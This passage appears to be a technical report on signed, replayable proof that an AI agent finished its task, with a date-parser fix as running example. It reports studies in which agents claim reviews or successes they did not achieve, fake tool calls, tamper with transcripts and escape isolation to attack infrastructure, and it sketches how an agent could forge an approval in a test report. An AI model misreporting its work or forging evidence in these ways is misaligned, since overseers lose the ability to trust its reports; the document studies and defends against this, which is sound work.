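# Portable, signed and replayable proof that an AI agent completed its task

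## Why an agent's report that it has finished is not evidence

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a payment service. When it stops, it normally writes a short report saying what it did and that the task is done. For a small job, the person who set the task can look over the result. For longer jobs, and for work that one company's agent does for another company, the recipient may read only the report. Portable, signed and replayable proof of completion is meant to give the recipient evidence to check. This evidence carries a signature and can be moved off the machine where the work happened. Someone elsewhere can then test it by rerunning the work or the check on it.

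In this report, the host is the machine and surrounding software that the agent runs on, and the operator is the party that controls the host. A tool call is one request from the model to a tool, such as "run this command" or "open this file", and the tool returns a result. The log, which researchers also call a transcript or trajectory, is the host's record of those calls and results, usually along with the model's messages.

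The running example is a buyer who maintains a program whose date parser rejects 29 February, and who hires an operator to have an agent fix it. On the operator's host, the agent reads the issue, edits the parser, runs the test suite and saves the change as a commit, a snapshot of the source code with its own identifier. The buyer, on another machine, receives the commit, a one-paragraph summary and the message "issue fixed, all tests pass". That message is a completion claim, a statement that a named task is done. The buyer is the relying party, the party that must decide whether to act on the claim, in this case by merging the commit and paying.

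In its message, the agent makes a claim about the code and also claims that the tests ran on exactly this commit and none failed. The buyer can read the code, but any test run took place on a machine the buyer has never seen, and the only support for the second claim in the delivery is the agent's own statement.

### How often such reports are wrong

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., Tara Research, 2026) measured whether agents' accounts of their work match what they did. The study gave twelve models five reviewing jobs, including vetting 240 mathematical proofs and making a go/no-go decision on a payments release. Each model did each job twenty times, except one that refused three of the jobs, for a total of 1,140 runs. A file counted as read if a single line unique to it appeared in any tool result. Even by this lenient test, agents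 left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%).

Of those 774 incomplete runs, 622 (80.4%) ended in a misleading report. In 409 the agent claimed a complete review, and in 213 it did not mention the gap. One agent opened one of 240 proofs and reported reading all of them in full. Another wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them.

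The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, against 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew that part of the material was unread. In a separate experiment on six of the models, telling agents to delegate reading to helper agents cut incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleadingly reported rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Smyth and colleagues caution against applying their rates to other work. They designed the tasks to stress thorough review because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behavior.

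A report can also be wrong about the outcome. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied what he calls false success, in which an agent says it completed a task but the state of the environment shows that it did not. One of his two data sets comes from AppWorld, a simulated collection of email, payment, shopping and other personal apps. An agent ends each task by writing "success" or "fail" into a database, and automatic tests then inspect the apps. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they always write "success". Among the 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, the agent had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%).

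The models in that data set are old, GPT-4o and its contemporaries. More importantly, the 75.8% is a share of failures, so it measures how often a failure is reported as a success and can't be used to estimate how often a reported success is false. In Advani's other data set, 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench with newer models, 616 of the 1,730 failures were false successes. That is 35.6% of failures, but 6.2% of all conversations.

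Both studies used constructed tasks. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary development work, using SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. It compared the claims in 435 sampled work reports with the records that preceded each report. It found that 162 reports (37.2%) had at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. Some of these faults are small, such as a wrong count of to-do items, so the figure is not a rate of failed tasks. It may also understate how many reports contain faults, because the annotators did not count claims they could not settle.

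Two of their cases resemble the buyer's situation. In one, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But it had pushed the branch to the main repository, while the pull request drew on a contributor's separate copy, which did not have the changes. In the other, an agent pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy". The healthy result was real, but it was for an older commit. In both cases the agent had done real work and checks had passed, but part of its report was false, which makes such errors hard to spot by reading. When users challenged a claim, resolving it took a mean of 4.3 more user turns.

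*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter standard. The benchmark has coding agents build other agents, and its audit counted a final report as unsupported only when the coding agent's own trajectory, files or feedback contradicted it. Six of 42 final reports were unsupported on tasks that started from an empty workspace, as were three of 19 on tasks that asked for a better score from a working agent. All nine were among the 40 reports in which the agent claimed completion, and the record contradicted none of the 21 in which it admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, the agent vouched for the output of a final program file, though it had never run that version. The agents that the coding agents built also reported outcomes that their own logs or state contradicted, in 13 of 33 editing runs.

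This audit sets a low standard, because a delivery's later failure on hidden cases did not by itself count against the report. The agents built from scratch averaged 11.2 points out of 100 on those cases.

| Study | What counted as wrong | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Report claimed full coverage or hid a gap | 774 reviews that left files unread | 80.4% |
| Advani, AppWorld | Agent wrote "success" | 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status | 75.8% |
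| Yang and colleagues | At least one unfaithful claim | 435 sampled reports from real sessions | 37.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, new agents | Records contradicted a completion claim | 42 final reports | 14.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, optimization | Records contradicted a completion claim | 19 final reports | 15.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, delivered agents | Logs or state contradicted a reported outcome | 33 editing runs | 39.4% |

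These studies show that false reports occur across many models and kinds of task, often enough that a buyer cannot rely on an agent's message to establish that the work is done. Their figures cannot be meaningfully averaged, and none measures how likely "all tests pass" is to be false when an agent reports it. The closest figure is from AgentSWE, where agents claimed completion in 40 reports and nine of those were contradicted, but the sample is small and the tasks were unusually hard.

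Errors of this kind also carry over into later work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests on the same code and ran hidden tests after each request, without giving the agents feedback. The agents submitted work once their own tests passed, even when those tests missed a mistake. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from clean code, and on average the agents completed 51% of the chains. Telling the agents only that external verification had failed, and allowing one round of repair, raised that to 59%. The agents could not replace this external check, because they were right only 53% of the time when asked whether a finished implementation was correct.

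### Why the operator's own log does not settle the matter

A log that the buyer gets from the operator is weaker evidence than the logs that exposed the false reports in the studies above. Smyth and colleagues ran the agents in their own containers and captured every tool call. For some tasks, Wang and colleagues kept a second ledger of what had changed, outside the product under test. The buyer has no such independent record, only a file that the operator chose to send.

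Such a file is ordinary text. Suppose the agent ran the tests three times, one test failed in the first two runs, and the third run left that test out. An operator who wants to be paid can delete the first two entries or alter the command in the third, and the remaining log will look normal. Even an honest operator may hold a false log, since an agent with a shell can often write to the host's log files. In one incident, OpenAI agents that were supposed to run in isolation attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Some of the agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried out ways to tamper with them. Smyth and colleagues cite a count by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which found that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts clearly contained faked tool calls.

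Even an unaltered log can fail to support an agent's report. In one session that Yang and colleagues describe, the agent cut a code checker's output to a single line, which gave the number of files checked and ended "No fixes applied". It then told the user "All clean". The line showed that the check had run, but not that it had found no errors, and a later run found one. In the "deployed and healthy" case, the record was accurate but was about another commit.

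Someone also has to read the log, or have another model read it. Advani tested five models as judges, with several sets of instructions. On the customer-service data, none scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, largely because the judges treated confident closing language as a sign of success. Yang and colleagues did much better by using a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and giving it the narrower job of comparing each claim with the preceding records. Their detector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The better model and the narrower job probably both helped. But a detector of this kind can only compare the report with the records it receives, so it can't detect a false claim if the operator has edited those records to match the report.

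Advani's customer-service data suggests that an independent check on the system's state might help. False success made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change that state. It made up 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. Advani offers this explanation only as a hypothesis, since it rests on one domain and 15 cases. It does fit the buyer's problem, which is that the buyer can see the host only through the party making the claim.

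### The cryptographic tools

Cryptography can establish which data a record is about, who vouched for it, and whether anyone has changed it since, but it cannot make a false record true. Six tools provide most of these checks.

A digest is a short fingerprint of data. The usual function, SHA-256, turns any string of bytes into 256 bits, normally written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The digest of `hello` begins `2cf24dba`, and that of `Hello` begins `185f8db3`. The same bytes always give the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that share one. If the record of a test run includes the digest of the source code under test, the buyer can compute the digest of the delivered code and compare the two. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026) uses digests this way to score repair tasks. A completion counts only if, among other conditions, the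 latest pass on each of two named checks is bound to the digest of the final source. Such a rule would have caught the AgentSWE report about a file that had never run in its final form.

A digest is computed from bytes, so two programs that write the same facts differently will get different digests. For example, `{"passed":225,"failed":0}` and `{"failed": 0, "passed": 225}` record the same result, but their order and spacing differ. A canonical form is a rule that picks one way of writing the data. Putting the keys in alphabetical order and removing spaces, for instance, turns both into `{"failed":0,"passed":225}`. The signer and checker must apply the same rule before computing the digest, or a correct record will fail its check.

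A digital signature ties data to the holder of a private key, which stays secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In a toy version of the RSA method, suppose the public key is the pair (33, 3), the private exponent is 7, and the digest of the record is 4. The signer computes 4⁷ mod 33, the remainder after dividing 4⁷ by 33, and gets the signature, 16. The buyer computes 16³ mod 33 and gets 4, which matches the digest. If someone had altered the record so that its digest became 5, the two numbers would not match. Anyone could work out the private exponent from numbers this small, so real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed these exact bytes, but an operator who holds the key can sign "all tests pass" without running a test.

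A shared-key code does a similar job with one secret that both sides hold. The common construction is HMAC, which hashes the message twice together with the key:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

Here H is a function such as SHA-256, K is the key padded to a fixed length, ipad and opad are fixed byte patterns, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit (exclusive or), and ‖ joins them end to end. With SHA-256, the key `key` and the message `The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog`, the code begins `f7bc83f4`. HMAC is fast and suits two parties who trust each other, but it is weak as evidence because anyone who can check a code can also make one. If the operator and the buyer share the key and later have a dispute, an auditor cannot tell which of them wrote the record.

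A hash chain protects the order and completeness of a series of records by putting each digest into the next. Let the log of the date-parser job have three entries: r₁ "edit parser", r₂ "tests: 1 failed" and r₃ "tests: all passed". The host computes

h₁ = H(r₁), h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ r₂), h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ r₃).

If the operator later removes the failed run, the last value becomes H(h₁ ‖ r₃), which differs from h₃. The buyer can detect the change only if the buyer or a third party received h₃ before the deletion. Otherwise the operator can recompute the chain from the edited entries and present a consistent log.

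To check an entry in a hash chain, the buyer needs the entries that follow it. A Merkle tree removes this need by hashing records in pairs. For four records, the host computes the digests a, b, c and d, then the pair digests p = H(a ‖ b) and q = H(c ‖ d), and finally the root, H(p ‖ q). To show that the third record belongs to the tree, the operator sends that record with d and p. The buyer hashes the record to get c, computes q from c and d, then computes H(p ‖ q) and compares it with a root obtained earlier. The other three records stay with the operator. The proof grows by one digest each time the number of records doubles, so a log of about a million entries needs about twenty digests.

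## What the proof must establish, and against whom

A buyer could receive correct digests, valid signatures and an intact hash chain, and still pay for a parser that mishandles 29 February. Whether the evidence is good enough depends on what the buyer needs to know and who might try to mislead them.

### Eight requirements

Two recent papers set out what such evidence needs. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the outside services an agent calls should sign records of those calls. Neither the agent nor the operator should be able to forge a record, and the agent's owner should be able to retrieve and verify it independently. Each record should come from a party that was present and separate from the agent, and it should be unreadable to whoever runs the public systems that store it. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) starts from the decision to merge, deploy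 or manufacture something. It calls for evidence that matches the exact artifact and is still current, with another check immediately before the step. Together with the ability to rerun a check, these make eight requirements for a completion claim.

The buyer can check *portable* evidence without access to the host. If the test results exist only on a dashboard in the operator's account, the buyer sees only what the operator chooses to display, and sees nothing once the account closes.

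Evidence is *authentic* if the buyer can tell who produced it. The buyer therefore has to get the signer's public key from somewhere other than the delivery. Otherwise the operator can invent a testing company, create a key for it and sign a passing report, and the signature will be valid.

*Claim-bound* evidence concerns this task and this artifact, here the commit. If the agent tidies the parser after the tests pass and then saves the commit, the passing result applies to code that the buyer never received. A test run on the right commit can also fail to support the claim, for example if it covered only the payment module.

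Evidence can match the commit and still not be *fresh*, because it describes an earlier state. Suppose the tests pass on Monday, and on Wednesday the buyer upgrades the calendar library that the parser uses. The commit's digest is unchanged, but nobody has tested the commit with the new library.

A check is *replayable* if someone else can run it again and compare the results. If the tests passed only because of a local patch on the operator's host, a second run on the buyer's machine would probably reveal that, while a line reading "all passed" would not. To run the tests again, the buyer needs the test files, the exact command and the library versions.

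*Complete* evidence leaves out nothing relevant to the claim. Evidence is incomplete if it shows that the agent fixed the parser but omits that it also deleted a failing test, or if the operator sends one passing run and withholds two failures. Under Koch's rule, a failure or error blocks a claim even when other evidence for it is a pass, but the rule applies only to results that reach the buyer. Completeness also needs a stated scope that an auditor could try to check, such as "every test run on this commit"; "everything that matters" is too vague.

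Some evidence has to stay *confidential*. The log of the parser job could contain the buyer's unreleased code or passwords the agent came across. Figuera's receipts, which are signed records of single actions, hold digests of a call's input and output instead of the data itself, and the service encrypts each receipt for the agent's owner. However, a buyer cannot rerun a test on data that the operator is not allowed to disclose.

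Evidence has no effect unless someone acts on it, so it must also be *enforceable*. The buyer's software might merge the commit on receiving the message "all tests pass" without opening the failing report in the same delivery. A gate is a control that blocks the merge or payment until the required evidence is there.

### Five adversaries

How much each requirement matters depends on whom the buyer has reason to fear. The table puts the possibilities in rough order of strength.

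| Adversary | What it can do | What happens if a requirement is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken agent | Misread a result or test the wrong version | Without claim-binding or freshness, a pass for other code or an earlier state counts as proof. |
| Deceptive agent | Use its tools to make the evidence look right | Without authenticity, it can write its own test report. Without completeness, it can hide failed runs. |
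| Dishonest operator | Control the host, its logs and its keys | Without portability, the buyer sees only the operator's display. Without an authentic outside signer, the operator can vouch for a run that never took place. |
| Compromised host | Let an intruder change results and use the operator's keys unnoticed | Without replay elsewhere, a false result carries an honest operator's signature. Without confidentiality, the intruder can read the buyer's secrets. |
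| Colluding outside services | Sign false records or withhold true ones | Without replay, the buyer has only false records that agree with one another. |

Enforcement matters against all five, because without a gate even an honest mistake leads to payment.

The order is rough because a dishonest operator can do most of what an intruder can. But unlike most intruders, an operator has a contract and a reputation to lose. An honest operator whose host is compromised will also defend a false result in good faith.

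Figuera's design assumes an adversary that controls the agent, the network path and all of the operator's monitoring, but has neither the services' signing keys nor the owner's decryption key. It also assumes that at least one service the agent calls is honest. If every service colludes with the operator, the owner cannot detect what they fabricate. Even without collusion, genuine receipts can't show that the agent did everything it should have done, because an agent that avoids a service leaves no receipt there.

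The buyer's best protection against collusion is to repeat the check, since a result from the buyer's own machine does not depend on anyone's testimony. This works for a test suite, but some claims cannot be checked by rerunning anything.

### Four statements that need separate evidence

A log can be verified even when the work is not done, though people often treat "the log is verified" as if it meant "the work is done". Four statements lie between these two, and each can be true while the next is false.

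The weakest claim is that the record is unaltered, which signatures and hash chains can support. An unaltered record does not prove that the recorded event happened, because an operator can sign an invented test run. To establish that the event happened, the buyer needs a witness the operator does not control or a technical limit on what the host could have recorded.

The third statement, that the check passed, needs evidence of the result as well as of the run, because a real test run can still fail. If the buyer reruns the tests on the delivered commit, the result supports this statement directly, and the operator's account of earlier runs matters much less.

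The buyer is paying for the fourth statement, that the task was done as intended. Suppose the agent changed the parser to accept 29 February in every year. A test with the date 29 February 2024 passes, and an honest service signs the result. But the parser also accepts 29 February 2023, which did not exist, so the fourth statement is false even though the first three are true.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) makes the same distinction between computational verification, which shows that an output meets a stated specification, and semantic verification, which would show that the output is correct about the world. Koomullil attempts only computational verification, because semantic verification would need a formal description of the world.

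For actions, Koch separates permission to act, the act itself, the observation of its outcome and the judgment that the outcome is acceptable. An approved payment may never go out, and if the connection drops at the wrong moment, the agent may not know whether it did.

### Checking a proof without trusting its author

In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula described a way to accept a program from a stranger. The party receiving the code, the consumer, publishes a safety policy, a set of rules about what the code may do. The producer sends the code with a formal proof that it obeys those rules. The consumer's own software reads the code and derives a logical formula, the verification condition, which, if true, guarantees that the code is safe under the policy. A small checker then goes through the proof of that formula step by step, and the consumer runs the code only if every step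 is valid.

Take a rule that a program may read only bytes 0 to 63 of a buffer. The program reads byte *i* after testing that *i* < 64, where *i* is a whole number and never negative. The verification condition is

for every whole number *i* ≥ 0, if *i* < 64 then *i* ≤ 63,

which is easy to prove. If someone changes the test in transit to *i* < 65, the consumer derives a different condition, one that is false for *i* = 64, and no valid proof of it exists. If a change leaves the code with a valid proof, the code is still safe to run, whoever made the change. The consumer therefore needs no signature and no opinion of the producer. Finding the proof may take great effort, but checking it is mechanical.

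The consumer still has to trust the policy, the checker and the software that derives the condition. The proof covers only the policy, so a network filter that throws away every packet could still carry a valid proof of memory safety.

### The Riemann hypothesis, re-checked on other people's machines

A recent mathematical proof comes closest to what the buyer would like to have. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model, Claude, and it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. A formal proof is one checked exhaustively, generally by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).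 In Lean, a program called the kernel does this checking.

A day later the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the result. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had built it and obtained the same exported proof file.
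3. The code proves that exact statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. The proof is valid, according to several checkers that different people had written in different programming languages.

The checkers worked on an exported file that contained only data, so any malicious code in the 17 million lines could not interfere with them.

Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat this. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published the exported proof, a 7.7-gigabyte download, with its SHA-256 digest and the commands to run. A second file, the challenge, holds the theorem statements with their proofs left blank and depends only on Mathlib. The fastest checker needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, and on 64 processor threads it accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of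 the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, started from Alpöge's original archive on servers at the University of Waterloo, and every check passed. One check lists the axioms, the statements that a proof assumes without proving. The list contained only Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof did not add the hypothesis itself as an axiom.

Both mathematicians ran their checks with Claude Code, an agent built on models from the same company as those that found the proof. Their pages are therefore partly an agent's account of its own work, but readers don't have to take that account on trust, because Sutherland published the files and Rubinstein published the scripts.

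In Sutherland's table, two checkers bundled with a recent release of Lean declined the proof because they did not support one construction in it, and they gave this a different exit code from a rejection. A newer version of one of them accepted the proof. Any verifier, meaning a program that checks evidence and returns a verdict, would have given a misleading result here if it could only return yes or no.

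A signature would have added little here. It could show that Alpöge published the file, but the checks would give the same result on an unsigned copy from a stranger. The digest is more useful because it lets two people confirm that they checked the same bytes. Freshness hardly matters because a valid proof stays valid, and earlier failed attempts don't affect its validity. The proof doesn't show how it was produced, so the claim that Claude did much of the work rests on Alpöge's account.

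Readers who rely on a proof checker no longer have to trust the author, but they do have to trust the checker, which can also fail. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, another famous open problem, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Lean's developers fixed the kernel and later added more checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof of its own consistency. The compiler beneath it could still have bugs, as de Moura (2026) concedes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, so the developers also produced a version in another language, Rust. Both versions accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

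No checker can tell whether the formal statement is the theorem people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

The statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers ℕ include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error would be noticed, since no proof of the statement would compile. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because its proof does compile. A month earlier, OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. For around 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

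For the Riemann hypothesis this risk was small, because the statement is short and was already in Mathlib. Other formal statements are much harder to check. In Buzzard's example, the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. They include the definitions of the sporadic groups, and when Buzzard wrote the post, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those.

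### Why a bug fix or a payment is harder

Someone could also write a theorem for the date parser, stating that it accepts a string if and only if the string names a real date in a given format. A proof of this theorem would rule out the fix that allows 29 February every year. The proof would have to apply to the code the buyer actually runs, including its libraries, and someone would still have to decide which formats count. Most tasks never get a specification this exact. The buyer has an issue written in English and some tests that try only a few dates.

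Koomullil's experiment with file-handling agents shows that a sound checker can still miss unsafe actions when its specification is incomplete. A Lean-checked program compared each proposed action with written conditions before allowing it. It blocked 67% of the injected unsafe actions, while a simple list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%. It missed its 95% target because the conditions did not cover the remaining attacks.

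A payment is harder in another way. Suppose an agent reports that it has paid a €400 invoice exactly once. No calculation can settle whether it did, and replaying the payment would send the money again. The buyer needs a record from the bank, which holds the ledger. The signature matters a great deal here because the evidence is only as good as the party that observed the event. Freshness also matters because the bank may later reverse the payment, and completeness because the agent may have paid twice.

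### Who would rely on such proof

The buyer in the running case must decide whether to merge and pay. Another agent might build on the same commit and would need a verdict that software can read. Figuera writes mainly for an agent's owner, who wants to know what the agent did in their name on someone else's infrastructure. An auditor may arrive a year later, when the host no longer exists, and will care more than the buyer about what is missing.

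Regulators are another likely audience. The European Union's AI Act already requires logging for high-risk systems, a category that covers AI in certain regulated products (Annex I) and in listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring (Annex III). An agent that repairs a date parser would not normally count as high-risk.

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these must include events relevant to spotting risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on sale, and monitoring its operation. For remote biometric identification, the logs must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Article 19, as reproduced on activemind.legal, requires providers to keep the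 logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

These duties do not apply yet. A July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, applies them from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market by then are generally covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

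Neither article specifies a file format, requires signatures or protection against later editing, or gives customers a way to check a log independently. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. The first part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers logging and was released as a draft for comment in May 2026. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that an international logging standard had reached its final draft stage, but that neither it nor the CEN-CENELEC draft was finished. By October, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that is still being updated, only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared, and it dealt with quality management. For now, a provider preparing for Article 12 has to choose its own log format, and it also holds the logs.

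## Tying evidence to an exact claim

A buyer can check a completion claim against a log, whatever the log's format, only if the claim is exact. "All tests pass" is too vague because it leaves out which tests ran, on which version of the code, with which libraries and when. It would be true even if the agent had deleted every test, since none would be left to fail. Before the work starts, the buyer therefore needs a completion contract that the agent cannot change. The contract lists what the operator must show before the buyer accepts the claim.

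### Writing out "all tests pass"

For the date parser, the contract could look like this:

```
task       issue 214, "parser rejects 29 February"; digest of its text
start      digest of the source code before the fix
artifact   one commit built on that code; the delivery must name it
check      command "run-tests --all"
           test files with digest T, software environment with digest E
results    every test in T ran and passed; none failed, none skipped
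           29 Feb 2024 accepted     29 Feb 2023 rejected
           29 Feb 2000 accepted     29 Feb 1900 rejected
run by     the test service that holds key K
time       result at most 24 hours old when the buyer accepts
policy     acceptance rules with digest P; a maintainer must approve
```

The buyer writes the contract before the commit exists, so the contract can only describe the commit, and the delivery supplies its digest. The completion claim is then just that the commit with digest D satisfies the contract with digest C. A record with a different D or C is about a different claim, and a program can detect the mismatch without understanding the code.

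The digest T stops the agent from dropping a failing test, and the rule against skipped tests stops it from switching one off. The four dates rule out a fix that accepts 29 February every year, and they cover century years, which are leap years only if divisible by 400. The policy line is needed because the same results can lead to different decisions under different rules. An older set of rules, for example, might not require a maintainer's approval.

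*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that each piece of evidence in a code review be tied to one clause of the specification. The reviewer then checks whether the evidence matches the clause instead of reading several hundred lines of unfamiliar code.

### A passing record for every requirement

Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, describe how MewDesign, a company that sells an AI design product, coordinates its coding agents. Each evidence record has six fields:

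e = ⟨claim, artifact, version, verifier, result, timestamp⟩

For the parser, one record might be ⟨"all tests in T pass", parser source, commit D, test service, pass, 14:05⟩. Let Q be the set of required claims, E(G) the records stored when the repository is in state G, and H(G) the current version of the code. The agents may close a task only under this condition:

close(G) ⇒ for every q in Q there is an e in E(G) with e.claim = q, e.version = H(G) and e.result = pass.

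Suppose every required check passes on commit D, and the agent then renames a variable and saves commit D′. Every record names D, but the current version is D′, so the task no longer has any valid evidence, even if the edit was harmless.

One kind of record also cannot replace another. At MewDesign, a deployment service once accepted a request before the running program had changed. Because an accepted request does not show that the new version is live, the company's agents now also have to read the running program's identity and health.

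Human approvals also apply to a single version. In the case Pang and colleagues trace in most detail, someone replied with the approval phrase plus extra text, and the agents waited two more hours for an exact reply. Later that day, a new commit arrived after testing, so the workflow discarded the earlier approval and test results. When an agent inspected the new version, the automatic tests still referred to an outdated state of the target branch, so the agent stopped.

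This is a single episode at a company where all the authors work, and they did not compare the method with any other. Their audit found five changes that had been locked to one version for testing. Three went on to a test release and two stopped.

The closure rule has two gaps. It requires only one passing record per claim, so two failures and a pass on the same commit would satisfy it. It also tracks only the version of the code, so old test results still count after the buyer upgrades the calendar library.

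### What a source of evidence can establish

Koch's rule that any failure blocks a claim closes the first gap. The design it belongs to, the Agile-V Assurance Spine, closes the second by listing, for each piece of evidence, the things whose change would invalidate it, such as a requirement, the environment, a tool or the hardware. The verifier may reuse the evidence only if it has confirmed that none of them has changed, and an incomplete list counts as "unknown". The upgraded library would therefore require a new test run.

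The design also limits what each source can vouch for. In MewDesign's records the verifier is just a name, and a test report is a text file that could contain any statement at all. Koch gives every source a capability profile, which lists the properties it is able to establish, and keeps these profiles where the agent cannot edit them. For a piece of evidence e, the verifier trusts only

TrustedProps(e) = properties(e) ∩ Cap(source(e)),

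which are the properties that e claims and that its source's profile also contains. If Req(c) is the set of properties that claim c needs, the evidence is sufficient only when

Req(c) ⊆ the union of TrustedProps(e) over all passing evidence e for c.

Suppose the claim "this commit may be merged" needs `tests_passed` and `human_authority`, but the unit-test runner's profile contains only `tests_passed`. An agent with shell access adds the line "approved by maintainer" to the test report, so the report now lists both properties. The verifier keeps only the properties that are in both the report and the profile, which removes `human_authority`. No other evidence supplies it, so the merge claim fails. Under the strict version of the rule, the verifier rejects the whole report because it lists a property outside the runner's profile. The approval has to come from a system that can authenticate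 the maintainer. For the same reason, a second AI review with a fresh prompt cannot count as a review by an independent organization.

The evidence must also match the exact policy. Once checking begins, the requirements, acceptance criteria and profiles are frozen. An agent may propose changes for future work, but it can't lower the standard after failing to meet it.

Koch's tests on scripted scenarios show that a program can apply these rules, but it is unknown how many bad deliveries they would stop in practice. The rules also depend on the profiles being correct. If someone mistakenly adds `human_authority` to the test runner's profile, the formula will accept the forged line.

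### Recomputing the claimed value

Both of these rules take the word "pass" from a record. Evidence-Carrying Termination (ECT), which Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, built and tested, recomputes the claimed result from the underlying tool calls. It uses three documents:

- The *contract* lists the required answers, the entities and dates they must cover, the number of receipts needed, the permitted calculations and the tolerance for rounding. The agent does not write it.
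- The *ledger* holds a receipt for each tool call, with digests of the arguments and the response, whether the call succeeded, and what it was about. A trusted program called the adapter writes it.
- The *certificate* is the agent's proposal. It names the task, gives a digest of the task description and a digest of the ledger, and makes one claim per answer in the form (slot, value, evidence IDs, transform). The slot is the name of the answer, and the transform is the calculation that produces it.

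Liu's own tasks are questions about data, but the method carries over to the parser. Suppose the contract requires the total number of failed tests from two runs, one on the date module and one on everything else. The agent claims ("failed tests", 0, [r7, r8], sum). The verifier then works through these steps:

1. It compares the digest of the task description with its own copy. A certificate for another issue fails here.
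2. It compares the task's identifier and the digest of the ledger. If someone has edited a receipt since the agent wrote the certificate, the digests differ.
3. It rejects duplicate or conflicting receipts, and checks that every required answer is present and no forbidden one has been added.
4. It looks up r7 and r8 and checks that both calls succeeded and passed validation.
5. It checks the scope: exactly two receipts, one for each part of the code, both for the delivered commit.
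6. It checks that the contract permits a sum here.
7. It adds the two failure counts. If r8 recorded one failure, the total is 1, and the claimed value of 0 is wrong.

The verifier returns "complete" only if every step succeeds. If any step fails or the verifier crashes, it returns "continue" with the reasons. The agent cannot supply its own code for step 7, because the verifier allows only a fixed list of operations such as sums, differences and sorting.

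Liu tested ECT in two experiments. The first used 48 synthetic tasks, 36 of which were held out for the final test. Each held-out task appeared once without a fault and eight times with a fault, each time a different one, such as a missing answer, evidence for the wrong date or a tool error inside an apparently successful response. The agent should not have stopped in any of the 288 faulty cases, and ECT returned "complete" for none of them. The main comparison was with the core of an existing termination critic, a program that decides whether an agent may stop. This core accepted 252 of the faulty cases and classified the other 36 as stuck. Both methods accepted all 36 cases without a fault.

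A language model that read the full log accepted 56 faulty cases, fewer than the critic did, but it also rejected 18 of the 36 good ones. A reference check with access to the correct answers accepted 144 faulty cases, presumably because many of the faults spoil the evidence but leave the answer correct.

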